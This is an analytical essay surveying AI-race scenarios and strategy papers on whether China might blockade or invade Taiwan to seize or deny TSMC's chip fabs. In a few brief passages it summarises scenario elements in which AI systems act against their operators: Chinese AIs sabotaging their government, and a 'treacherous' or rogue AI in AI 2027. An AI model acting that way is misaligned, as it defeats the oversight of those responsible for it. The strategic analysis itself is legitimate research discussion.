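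Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the country's own AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress the protesters. A coup removes the Communist Party from power, and the world moves toward a federal government under obvious American control.

China's restraint therefore ends badly for its rulers, who die along with nearly everyone else in one ending and lose power in the other. A Chinese leader who thought either ending likely would have a stronger case for war in 2027 than any character in the story makes. Real leaders may not think either ending likely, and even one who did might expect a war to be worse.

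### What Washington prepares for

In August 2027, American officials draw up a plan to hand other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. They also ask the Pentagon, as "a final option", to prepare physical attacks on Chinese data centers, such as missile strikes. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, though the administration would rather extend its lead. To build goodwill in case of a conflict, the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies some access to OpenBrain's AI.

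No one in Washington plans to defend Taiwan, or works out how American companies would manage without TSMC, in either the main story or the endings. This is odd for a government that buys more than 80 percent of its AI chips from one company and considers the AI race a matter of national survival. The deployment of February 2027 suggests that American forces might fight for the island, but China never tests this, so AI 2027 can leave the question open.

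The plan to strike Chinese data centers would also carry serious risks. China has put more than half of its AI compute in the Tianwan zone, beside what AI 2027 describes as the largest nuclear power plant in the world. By October, characters in the scenario consider such strikes "extreme and unlikely", and the President never orders them.

The United States and China weaken each other's AI projects largely by hacking rather than by fighting over Taiwan. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow its research by about 25 percent in December 2027 and 40 percent two months later. By then, the most promising targets are the zone's power, its few human staff and the supply chain for its chips. Having these alternatives may be the scenario's best implicit argument for why the two countries do not go to war.

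### The authors' case for an American lead

Many readers thought that the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that compute will decide the race. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, and it expects those shares to hold through 2027. It assumes that China will gather most of its chips into one national project with 10 percent of the world total, while the leading American company will have 15 to 20 percent. It therefore gives the United States a lead of only three to six months, despite the country having five times as many chips as China. In the scenario itself, China's entire share falls to 10 percent by August 2027 instead of holding at 15 percent.

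AI 2027 also considers whether China could make up the difference with talent. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. By that estimate, having two to four times as many good researchers as the United States would barely help China.

Aschenbrenner had argued that China could compete using its own chips and plentiful electricity. AI Futures Project is more doubtful about the chips, because China's SMIC gets fewer usable chips from its process and those chips perform worse. To catch up, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. A recent Huawei system needed about twice the chip area to match the performance of Nvidia's, even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. AI Futures Project also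 does not expect electricity to hold back American companies by 2027 or 2028.

In AI 2027, Beijing has less to gain from attacking Taiwan soon than it does in Situational Awareness. As long as China needs smuggled chips and Taiwanese wafers, it has reason to wait until its own chip industry is ready.

AI 2027 treats Taiwan mainly as an asset America already has. TSMC relies on machines from the United States and its allies, "putting it within the US sphere of influence". That influence does not protect the factories from missiles or the island's ports from a blockade.

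They would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on how to develop AI responsibly. If Washington does intend to race, they think its top priority should be enforcing chip sanctions, "higher even than national defense". The scenario gives a reason for caution about this advice, because the hawks call for action against Taiwan immediately after export controls are tightened in August. Stricter controls should lengthen the American lead, but they also weaken the silicon shield.

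American dependence on Taiwan looks even greater in Alexander's later estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that its advantage is still growing. He credits TSMC for the number of chips the United States can produce.

### The missing invasion

One reader of *Why America Wins* was "a bit surprised" to find no version in which China invades Taiwan in 2025 or 2026, since "all bets would be off then". The post does not discuss an attack, and its forecast that each country's share will stay about the same assumes that Taiwan keeps shipping chips. With less than a month of 2026 left, China has not invaded, so the omission has not made the forecast less accurate so far. The question of an invasion also applies to 2027 and 2028, when the characters have more reason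 to fight.

*AI 2027* builds its story by choosing a plausible next step each time, and an invasion of Taiwan is unlikely in any given year, which could justify leaving one out. Even Manifold's 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 makes peace the better guess. But a forecaster who always picks the most likely next step will leave out every disaster with a one-in-five chance, including those that would change the rest of the story. The risk of war should also be higher than Manifold's figure in a world like the one in *AI 2027*, because that figure is an average over many possible futures, and in most of them no Chinese leader believes that American AI is about to overthrow him.

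The introduction to *AI 2027* compares the project to forecasting a third world war, and defends it by arguing that it is also worthwhile for the US military to game out Taiwan scenarios. The project drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but the introduction gives no breakdown of how often players attacked or blockaded Taiwan. If they did so in half the games, the decision to leave out an attack would look selective. If they almost never did, the exercises would give that decision some support, within the usual limits of such games.

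AI 2027 says that the exercises forced its team to be concrete and that they explored many other branches while writing. They also announced thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could include a war.

### Later forecasts and AI 2040

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for the first milestone, an AI that can outperform the best human programmers at lower cost. In July 2025 the authors pushed the median for that milestone back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

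These delays make Taiwan more important to the race. If the intelligence explosion starts in 2029 or 2030, American companies will first need several more years of new chips, and an attack in 2027 or 2028 would hurt them much more than the one the hawks propose in August 2027. New TSMC plants in the United States would reduce that damage if they grow quickly enough. China would also have more time to develop its own chip industry. AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if sanctions remain leaky, or by the late 2030s if Washington enforces them well. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s.

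In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it described in the launch post as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* seek this kind of slowdown but fail to get it. Such an agreement would remove the stated reason for the war threat of December 2027. China would still have its older reasons for wanting Taiwan, and the preparations it was making "anyway" would remain.

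How much the fabs matter under such a plan depends on what the two governments restrict. Commenters on *AI 2040* describe a plan in which governments deliberately hold back better algorithms and most progress comes from additional compute. That would keep Taiwan's factories at the center of AI development for another decade. One commenter would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting chip production would make the fabs less valuable as targets, but the governments would need reliable control over what TSMC makes.

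The treaty might also break down. One commenter thinks the authors expect this to happen eventually, and the countries to return to an arms race. They would then have much more compute than they do now, and unless chipmaking had moved elsewhere by then, Taiwan's fabs would again be a target.

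## Scenarios in which China moves against Taiwan before AGI arrives

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), written within days of *AI 2027*'s publication, adds the invasion of Taiwan that the original left out. It keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and most of the original's technical assumptions but changes the politics. China invades in late 2026, TSMC's engineers wreck their own factory, and superhuman AI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade. Yitz, who posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, didn't consider this the most likely future and only wanted to show that a slower one was possible. "Optimistic" was partly a joke, since the story includes a depression and a war.

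Other writers have set a Taiwan crisis before AGI, but they disagree about whether AI causes it. In some scenarios, China moves to get chips or to stop America from getting them. In others, it moves for reasons that predate the AI race, and the crisis slows AI progress as a side effect.

### An invasion to get chips

In Yitz's story, a tariff war in 2025 turns into what people call a "Second Great Depression", and most AI companies close or nearly close. By early 2026 the United States gets very few chips from Taiwan. OpenBrain gets by on existing chips because no competitor can gather more. China has mostly old or smuggled chips and can't keep up with even OpenBrain's slow growth. Its leaders, who had always planned to take Taiwan, move the date forward by a year or two.

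Washington issues threats but does not intervene. Many American politicians have stopped caring about Taiwan because so few of its chips now reach the United States, and a dispute over trade restrictions has soured relations. Taiwan's allies are already used to living without its chips, so it has lost its silicon shield before the invasion begins.

The invasion mostly succeeds, but China doesn't get the factory. Both countries then hurry to build a replacement, which will take more than four years. The president limits how many chips OpenBrain can use so other industries get some. China has no such rule and pools everything it has. OpenBrain still owns the world's largest cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times the size of its current ones.

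AI keeps improving for a while, and in early 2027 DeepCent has a system, A1, that is somewhat better than its best human researcher. But copies of A1 think so much alike that thousands of them are worth only about ten very fast researchers, not the thousands officials expected, and they only triple the speed of research. By the end of the year the cost of compute has halved, which is too little for a much better generation of models, and the world is heading into an "AI winter", a long spell of slow progress.

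This slowdown depends heavily on Yitz's assumption that copies of A1 can't think differently from each other, as well as on the loss of TSMC. If they could, they could keep finding better algorithms on the chips DeepCent already has, which is how most of the late progress in *AI 2027* happens. A commenter called mishka described the assumption as "very questionable" and an important crux. Most people in Yitz's story agree by late 2026 that AGI has arrived, so on a loose definition of AGI, the war comes too late to prevent it and delays only superintelligence.

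China's plan is also strange because it depends on capturing the fabs intact. A commenter on a later post about Taiwan recalled reading that the American and Taiwanese governments intend to make the fabs permanently unusable if China takes the island, and Chinese planners are presumably aware of such reports.

Yitz's date for an invasion has nearly passed. As of early December 2026, China has not invaded Taiwan, and the events that were supposed to lead up to an invasion haven't happened either. American companies have kept buying from TSMC. Missing the date matters little for a story meant as a proof of concept, and China could still attack in 2027 or 2028. But Yitz's reason for American neutrality has become less convincing, because the United States now has much more to lose in Taiwan than the story assumed.

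Kokotajlo thought the idea plausible and considered *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* the best of the few alternative scenarios that readers had sent in by then, but he complained that it "ends too soon". It closes at the end of 2027 with activists hoping for a treaty that would limit new fabs until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo wanted to know what happens in 2028 and 2029. That is a fair question, because the two governments are already building their new fabs as fast as they can and show no sign of wanting a treaty.

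### An attack to stop an American lead

China has a different aim in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios, each with two endings, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the outside advisers. The "Arms race" scenario resembles *AI 2027* for its first three years. In both, the US and China each have a national AI project, China steals model weights, and the US responds with a cyberattack. But in "Arms race", China carries out its threat against Taiwan.

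Early in the scenario, by mid-2026, American intelligence agencies using AI to search their data find evidence that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029. Officials disagree about whether to intervene, and secret war games suggest that intervention might fail to save the island. Later that year, the president brings three leading AI companies into a secret government project. China finds out, merges its own companies into a consortium near the Three Gorges Dam, and orders the chipmaker SMIC to prioritize AI chips over phone chips.

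Export controls have already cut Beijing off from Taiwan's advanced chips, so an invasion or a blockade now looks more attractive to it. China probably couldn't run captured fabs, but that hardly matters because it wants to deny the chips to the United States.

In 2027 China steals the weights of several American models and catches up by June, though it struggles to run the models well on its own hardware. Washington stops European companies from selling chipmaking tools and spare parts to China. In February 2028 an American cyberattack on the power supply of China's AI project delays the project by a month. China's leaders now think the United States may have superhuman AI before 2029, which would let it intercept their missiles or disable their nuclear forces before they can use them.

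In July 2028 the Chinese president proposes in a worldwide broadcast that China and the United States pause military AI, and threatens action in the Taiwan Strait if the Americans refuse. They refuse because they couldn't verify a pause. Having made the threat in public, the president has a reason to follow through, since backing down would humiliate him at home and abroad. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider much the same threat and then drop it without explanation.

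In one ending, China invades Taiwan in August. Cyberattacks hit the island's infrastructure and American military networks, and missiles strike US bases in Japan and the Philippines. The United States defends the island with thousands of drones it has hidden in warehouses. TSMC's plants blow up soon afterwards, and the scenario leaves open who destroyed them. Both sides have automated so much of their command systems that retaliation takes seconds. As the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on US data centers that support American military operations. The scenario ends with Washington hitting Chinese data centers in return and warning that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

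In the other ending, the Chinese navy blockades Taiwan without landing troops. Washington gives China 72 hours to lift the blockade. China replies that it won't rule out nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI work, and the American president gives way. Both countries pause some military AI programs. The United States promises not to further restrict exports of AI hardware or attack Chinese infrastructure, and in exchange China lifts important tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals. The published terms don't mention Taiwan's status.

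China therefore gets much of what it wanted by blockading Taiwan, but nothing by invading. Beijing can bargain by offering to leave an undamaged Taiwan alone, but nobody can use burned fabs as leverage. Still, the nuclear threat seems to have more effect than the threat to the chip supply, which comes very late, like the hawks' plan in *AI 2027*.

Unlike a chip shortage, the truce slows AI through government restrictions. Neither side can tell whether a data center is serving ordinary customers or secretly improving a military model, so governments restrict commercial AI as well, and markets crash. Foreign auditors move into data centers and chip plants. The best hope for a lasting peace is a new generation of tamper-proof chips that record all training. These chips are about two years away, and making them requires keeping the fabs running.

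Another of the think tank's scenarios, "Unstable pause", mentions Taiwan only briefly. Some American officials in it believe that further AI advances could bring a decisive advantage in a war over the island, but nobody attacks Taiwan.

### A war for older reasons

In both stories, Chinese leaders are thinking about AI when they decide to attack. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that they may attack before either government takes AGI seriously. Its author, who disclaims expertise on China, points to preparations unrelated to AI. China is building landing barges that resemble the Mulberry harbors, the artificial ports the Allies towed to Normandy in 1944. It practices landings with civilian ferries, many of which it has modified for military use. Its exercises around Taiwan have become so frequent that one could quickly become a blockade. Its leaders may also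 believe that slower growth and an aging population will weaken China relative to the United States, and Xi, who is in his seventies, may want unification in his lifetime.

These are reasons to think that China could fight and might want to, but they are weaker evidence that it will. The argument requires only a moderate risk of war, though, if AGI is far enough away.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI is 5 percent a year. The chance that war comes before AGI is then about 10 percent (1 − 0.95²) if AGI is two years away, and about 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸) if it is eight years away. Forecasters who expect AGI very soon can reasonably leave such a war out of their stories, but those who expect it in the mid-2030s are leaving out an event with perhaps a one-in-three chance of happening first.

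The post originally said the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved to the later view. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this was a misleading reading of their new model. The author changed the wording to "some of the forecasters" and conceded that a median date in the early 2030s leaves a 50% chance of an earlier one. The argument still stands after the correction, but it is narrower. It is strongest for people who think AGI is unlikely this decade, and the author tells readers who are confident of an earlier date to give it less weight.

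The post says forecasters may leave wars out of a model, but should tell readers they have done so and estimate how likely those wars are. Its example is a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034, and only because American hackers have attacked Chinese AI projects. A crisis in the strait could begin before then for reasons unrelated to AI.

A war of this kind would slow AI by interrupting the supply of chips, but estimates of how long the interruption would last vary widely. The post cites one estimate that other manufacturers would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter thought the damage would now be smaller than analysts had expected in 2022, because TSMC's plant in Arizona is already working. A 20-month interruption would set AI developers back about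 one generation of chips, while a 15-year one would rule out AGI in the 2030s.

The reason for the war would also affect what each side destroys. The author expects Taiwan's fabs to be lost in almost any serious fighting, but thinks China's own fabs have a good chance of surviving if the war isn't mainly about AI, because American commanders would have less reason to take the nuclear risk of bombing the Chinese mainland. In a war over AI, like the one the think tank describes, China's fabs would be near the top of the target list. The author is uncertain who would come out ahead, since China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it now buys or smuggles.

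Taiwan's own government does very little in these stories. One commenter on the post asked why, and whether Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening catastrophic damage. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons program until the United States made it stop in the late 1980s, and it now builds cruise missiles that may be able to reach the Three Gorges Dam. Another commenter replied that conventional missiles could hardly break a dam containing that much concrete, and that a new nuclear program would probably bring on the war it was meant to prevent. A third doubted that a small island so close to China could launch its weapons in time or keep enough of them safe. These replies make a Taiwanese deterrent look unlikely before 2030, but the complaint about the scenarios is still fair, because the only Taiwanese people who affect events in Yitz's story are the engineers with access to the machines.

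### A squeeze without a landing

China may be able to gain control of Taiwan without the risk of landing troops. One blogger's deliberately hopeful scenario begins in April 2028, when the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan and insists on inspecting every ship that leaves. Departing aircraft have to land on the mainland for inspection, and China threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane avoid it. Taiwan complies. Its trade falls by about 5 percent and its air travel by 20 percent, and the United States responds with more sanctions but no military action. China does not seize the chips that American rules forbid it to buy, though it hints that it may do so later.

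After six months of negotiation, Taiwan recognizes Beijing as its legitimate ruler. Beijing immediately gets a veto over new Taiwanese laws, but Taiwan otherwise governs itself for ten years. After that, it can expect roughly what happened to Hong Kong. But near the end of the ten years, superintelligent AIs persuade most countries, including China, to adopt new forms of government, which makes the dispute between Beijing and Taipei irrelevant.

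The blogger gives this kind of settlement, an agreement without casualties, only a 25 percent chance, and part of the reasoning behind the settlement is shaky. In the scenario, Taiwan gives in largely because China makes far more drones, over 6 million a year against perhaps 10,000, according to figures from an AI search engine. A reader pointed out that most of these drones are small craft suited to trench warfare, and that only heavy long-range drones would matter in a mostly aerial battle over Taiwan.

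AI companies would barely notice this crisis while it was happening, because the fabs would keep working and the chips would still leave the island. The consequences would come later, because TSMC would be operating under a government whose new laws Beijing could block. Any American restriction that required new Taiwanese legislation would then need China's consent. The blogger admits to being confused about who would end up with the chips, which is the most important question for the AI race.

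*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which China could blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands, then offer to stop in exchange for looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. A president who didn't believe in AGI might see this as an easy way to end a crisis, or even to open a market for American companies. China could then gain a large advantage in AI without having sought one, from an American government that didn't realize its value.

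A squeeze could be harsher than the blogger imagines if China stops ships arriving in Taiwan, which would cut off fuel, rather than only inspecting departing ships, which would delay exports. In autumn 2025, Sibylline, a private intelligence firm, published a report predicting a cluster of crises around 2027. According to Forces News' *Polycrisis*, the firm estimates that Taiwan has stocks of about 39 days of coal and 11 days of natural gas. At those levels, a quarantine could start shutting down industry within weeks, long before sanctions had much effect on China. Sibylline associates an interruption of Taiwan's trade, especially in chips, with a loss of about 5 percent of world GDP.

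### Several wars at once

Sibylline predicts a "polycrisis", in which separate shocks set each other off. It expects China to start with a quarantine or a blockade. Russia might then test NATO, and North Korea might keep American forces in Asia busy with missile tests or cyberattacks. The firm chose 2027 partly because Western countries will not have finished rearming by then. AI is another reason for the date, because Sibylline considers it plausible that the first country to develop superhuman AI will take all the gains, which makes Taiwan's chips worth fighting over soon.

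In this scenario, Washington has too few forces for all the places that need them. A quarantine makes the problem worse because it looks like law enforcement, which weakens the legal case for a quick military response. AI progress would slow along with most of the world economy.

Sibylline updated the report after the American war with Iran in 2026. Olsen, one of the report's three authors, argues in *The Polycrisis Has Begun* that the original thesis is stronger than before, because a regional war had disrupted energy markets, shipping and military stockpiles worldwide. He still considers a slow quarantine led by the coast guard more plausible than an invasion.

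The Iran war supports the claim that shocks spread, but it gives less support to the claim that they bring on a crisis over Taiwan. China did not move against Taiwan while the United States was fighting in the Middle East. This is weak evidence, because China may have been waiting for its forces to be ready in 2027, but it counts slightly against the idea that American distraction is enough to prompt a move. In July, *10 Questions That Will Shape the Rest of 2026* (Olsen, 2026) still listed Taiwan as an open question. If the polycrisis can already have begun without a Taiwan crisis, it's hard to see what would show that the prediction was wrong.

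A forum post from the same year, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, imagines the best case for Beijing. China attacks Taiwan while the wars over Ukraine and Iran are still going on, and the United States loses control of the outcome. Economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China becomes the world leader in AI by 2030 or earlier. The post calls this "just a scenario" and also describes forces working against it. A long war with Iran would give China an opening, but a quick American victory could give Washington more control over China's oil imports.

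The post doesn't show that China's AI companies would come through a war in better condition than American ones, which they would need to do for China to take the lead. One commenter observed that China is the world's most important industrial power and the United States is one of its main customers, so a war that ended their trade could cause an economic crisis in both countries. Cyber or electromagnetic pulse attacks on power grids would hold back data centers on both sides of the Pacific. China's companies might still fare better, since the country has plenty of electricity and factories.

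### Discovering AGI in the middle of a war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if leaders who had started a war for other reasons came to understand AGI during the fighting. Each government would then see the other's laboratories as military targets. The post predicts attacks on fabs and data centers, secret crash programs and assassinations, with little room for safety research or negotiation. It also raises the possibility that the two countries would sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI came much later.

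A war over Taiwan would take away the chance governments have in peacetime to discuss a pause in AI development before they are desperate. They would be learning how much AI matters from generals and spies, while their communications were damaged and their citizens were dying. Any inspection agreement would require them to let the enemy into their most sensitive buildings.

Kokotajlo asked what happens after Yitz's story stops. One answer came from StanislavKrym, another commenter, who argued that destroying Taiwan's fabs could bring both countries to similarly dangerous AI by 2030 or earlier, with neither able to slow down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States can shut down a treacherous AI because it still has compute to take from OpenBrain's competitors. If war has already made Washington merge its AI companies, there are no competitors left to take compute from. If the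 war has also left the two countries with about equal compute, whichever one pauses to fix its AI falls behind.

StanislavKrym admits that his model is oversimplified, since it assumes the United States would make no chips after the war, which is too pessimistic given the Arizona plant alone. The point about spare compute doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Yitz's characters do, that losing the fabs would give the world time to make AI safe. The delay would last years, but two hostile governments would probably spend that time rebuilding chip plants and getting as much as they could out of their remaining chips.

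## Scenarios in which taking Taiwan puts China ahead

In Yitz's story, the loss of Taiwan's fabs slows AI in both countries. The essay *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues more directly than the scenarios do that this loss could put China ahead. Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, have acted on a similar idea. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly because of computing power.

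### Why an invasion might favor China

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the essay came out. They discuss Taiwan in a chapter on how countries can stay competitive, separately from the proposal for mutual sabotage that made the essay well known.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI chips are becoming a source of national power. Once AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a country's strength depends on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. The West gets nearly all of its best chips from Taiwan, while China already has to rely more on its own plants, so the West would lose a larger share of its new chips in an invasion than China would. They conclude that a blockade or an invasion might end the West's advantage in AI and could give China a decisive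 one.

The last step is harder to reach than the others, because a country can lose more than its rival and still be ahead. Suppose American companies have five times as many AI chips as Chinese ones, roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, and get no new ones after the invasion. If China's stock doubles every year, it catches up in a little over two years. If the stock grows by 50% a year, catching up takes almost four. This calculation leaves out fabs in other countries, which would help the United States, and the Taiwanese wafers and smuggled chips that China would lose.

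An invasion could decide the race if superintelligence is still several years away, but probably not if it is only months away, as it is when the hawks make their case in *AI 2027*. China would also have to expand its own chip production quickly, as Aschenbrenner thought it might.

### Making the chips at home

Hendrycks and colleagues want Western countries to make AI chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. They accept that this would be expensive but think the West may be unable to stay competitive without it. Aschenbrenner had considered domestic chipmaking less urgent.

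New American fabs would solve only part of the problem, because a blockade would still cut off finished chips if the processors had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The program would also take years. During that time, a Chinese leader who believed that taking Taiwan would put China ahead would have a reason to invade sooner, since the benefit would shrink with each plant that opened in Arizona. Americans might also become less willing to fight for Taiwan as they came to need its chips less. These problems don't make domestic chipmaking a bad idea, but they suggest that the most dangerous time could be just before it succeeds.

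### How MAIM is supposed to work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the essay's main proposal, rests on the assumption that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain control over it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the threatened power would sabotage the rival's AI project first. Each side knows this, so neither should gain much by trying to reach superintelligence alone. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

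The proposed escalation ladder begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider might tamper with training data or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that isn't enough, a government could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or on nearby power plants. Missile strikes on data centers are higher on the ladder, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Threats against targets unrelated to AI are higher still.

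In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for the fully automated research that would drive an intelligence explosion. They want governments to tell each other in advance what they would consider intolerable, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. The original essay denies advocating attacks. It claims that data centers are already easy to sabotage, so the United States and China are in this situation whether they like it or not.

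### Are Taiwan's fabs a target?

Hendrycks and colleagues list "AI chip fabrication facilities" among the targets insiders might covertly sabotage, but leave them out of their diagram of the escalation ladder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses MAIM as one possible future, ends its version of the ladder with the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years if they desired". They don't mention Taiwan there, but most of that supply comes from the island.

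The fabs have some advantages as targets. A company can rebuild a data center or move a training run elsewhere, but it can't quickly replace TSMC. Fabs are also easier to assess from outside than AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Even if a government can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence, it can roughly estimate how many chips the rival is getting.

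But the fabs are a poor target for MAIM, which is meant to stop one dangerous project at the last moment. If an American company had already begun an intelligence recursion on installed chips, China would have to hit the data centers to stop it. Attacking the fabs makes sense only much earlier, before anyone has crossed the line that MAIM is supposed to enforce. It would also hurt nearly everyone who buys advanced chips, including Chinese companies, so it would be an odd way to warn a single AI laboratory.

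Capturing the fabs is even harder to describe as deterrence. MAIM is meant to preserve a balance of power, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear an invasion because it could shift that balance in China's favor. By their own logic, an invasion would be a bid for dominance and would give the United States grounds to sabotage Chinese AI. Quiet tampering inside a fab is the only operation against Taiwan's chip industry that clearly belongs on their escalation ladder.

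The remedy of building domestic fabs also conflicts slightly with MAIM, which works only while both countries' AI projects remain vulnerable. Domestic fabs would remove one American weakness, though the data centers would still be exposed. To interrupt the supply of chips, China would have to attack American territory, which would be much more dangerous than sabotage in Taiwan.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

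*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes the criticism most relevant to Taiwan. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress comes in small steps, so it is hard for China to decide which one warrants a response. Sabotage might also fail, or set a project back only briefly.

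Wildeford and Delaney consider credibility the biggest problem. An attack meant to stop an AI project could start a war, and fear of that war might deter the attacker. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war.

Neither writer discusses Taiwan, but the objection is relevant to it. If nuclear threats protect data centers in Texas, Taiwan's fabs may look like a safer target, because Washington has never clearly promised to defend the island. But China couldn't hide its role in a blockade or invasion, and thousands of people might die. An attack large enough to change the AI race would therefore carry much of the escalation risk that makes threats against data centers hard to believe.

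Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before it becomes dangerous, so a government need not survive a first strike, and the sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. They cite American generals, who have indicated they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and say no rival has tested where the line is.

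That example supports the critics at least as much. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept other countries from taking down the American power grid, it should also discourage China from attacking the power plants that supply American AI. The reply answers the complaint about vague red lines fairly well, but it doesn't explain why China would accept the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that much of the danger comes from the race itself. They expect poor information and sudden breakthroughs to push governments toward attacking early even if nobody adopts MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models. China's AI program is much stronger than Russia's, so by this reasoning China has more options to try before war.

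Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that better surveillance and cybersecurity could make covert sabotage and hacking ineffective. MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. This is discouraging for Taiwan, because a fab is harder to hide or move underground than a research program is to encrypt. As American companies protect their models better, their chip supply becomes a more attractive target by comparison.

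Several RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less rewarding. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had objected that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has since proposed replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would accomplish little. Chip production outside Taiwan is an obvious part of such a plan and fits it better than it fits MAIM, although Hendrycks and colleagues were recommending it a year earlier.

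### Intelligence Rising: a game about the race

Hendrycks and colleagues reason about what governments would do, while players of the game Intelligence Rising act it out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of them had helped design the game, mainly to teach people about AI risk, and ran all of the sessions.

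The players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft or Alphabet on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and it also decides which AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some of them secret.

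A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. Each team has a budget and scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. Research moves the teams through four levels of technology, the last of which is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. A team that reaches that level still has to roll to find out whether its system is safe.

In the ordinary version of the game, a single research score combines computing power, data and researchers. A team can raise its score by hiring scientists or investing in chipmaking, and other teams can lower it by interrupting the chip supply. Computing power became so important to the players that the designers added a separate rule for it at one participant's request.

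### What happened when China invaded

Compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan in "around a third of the most recent games". In those games the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's plants. American and other Western companies suffered a serious setback, because they could get new chips only from factories outside Taiwan.

China benefited only in some cases, when it managed to resume production in the captured plants. Whether China could run them at all is a technical question that can't be settled by rolling dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't report how long the restart took. Since a turn covers about two years, a facilitator could let the plants restart by the next turn without deciding whether the work had taken six months or twenty months.

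The games assumed that TSMC's Arizona factory would open in 2026 or 2027. The company's plans then slipped toward 2028, so in 2024 the designers worried that a real invasion might hurt Western companies more than it had in the games. The factory opened sooner than they feared, but its capacity is still small compared with Taiwan's.

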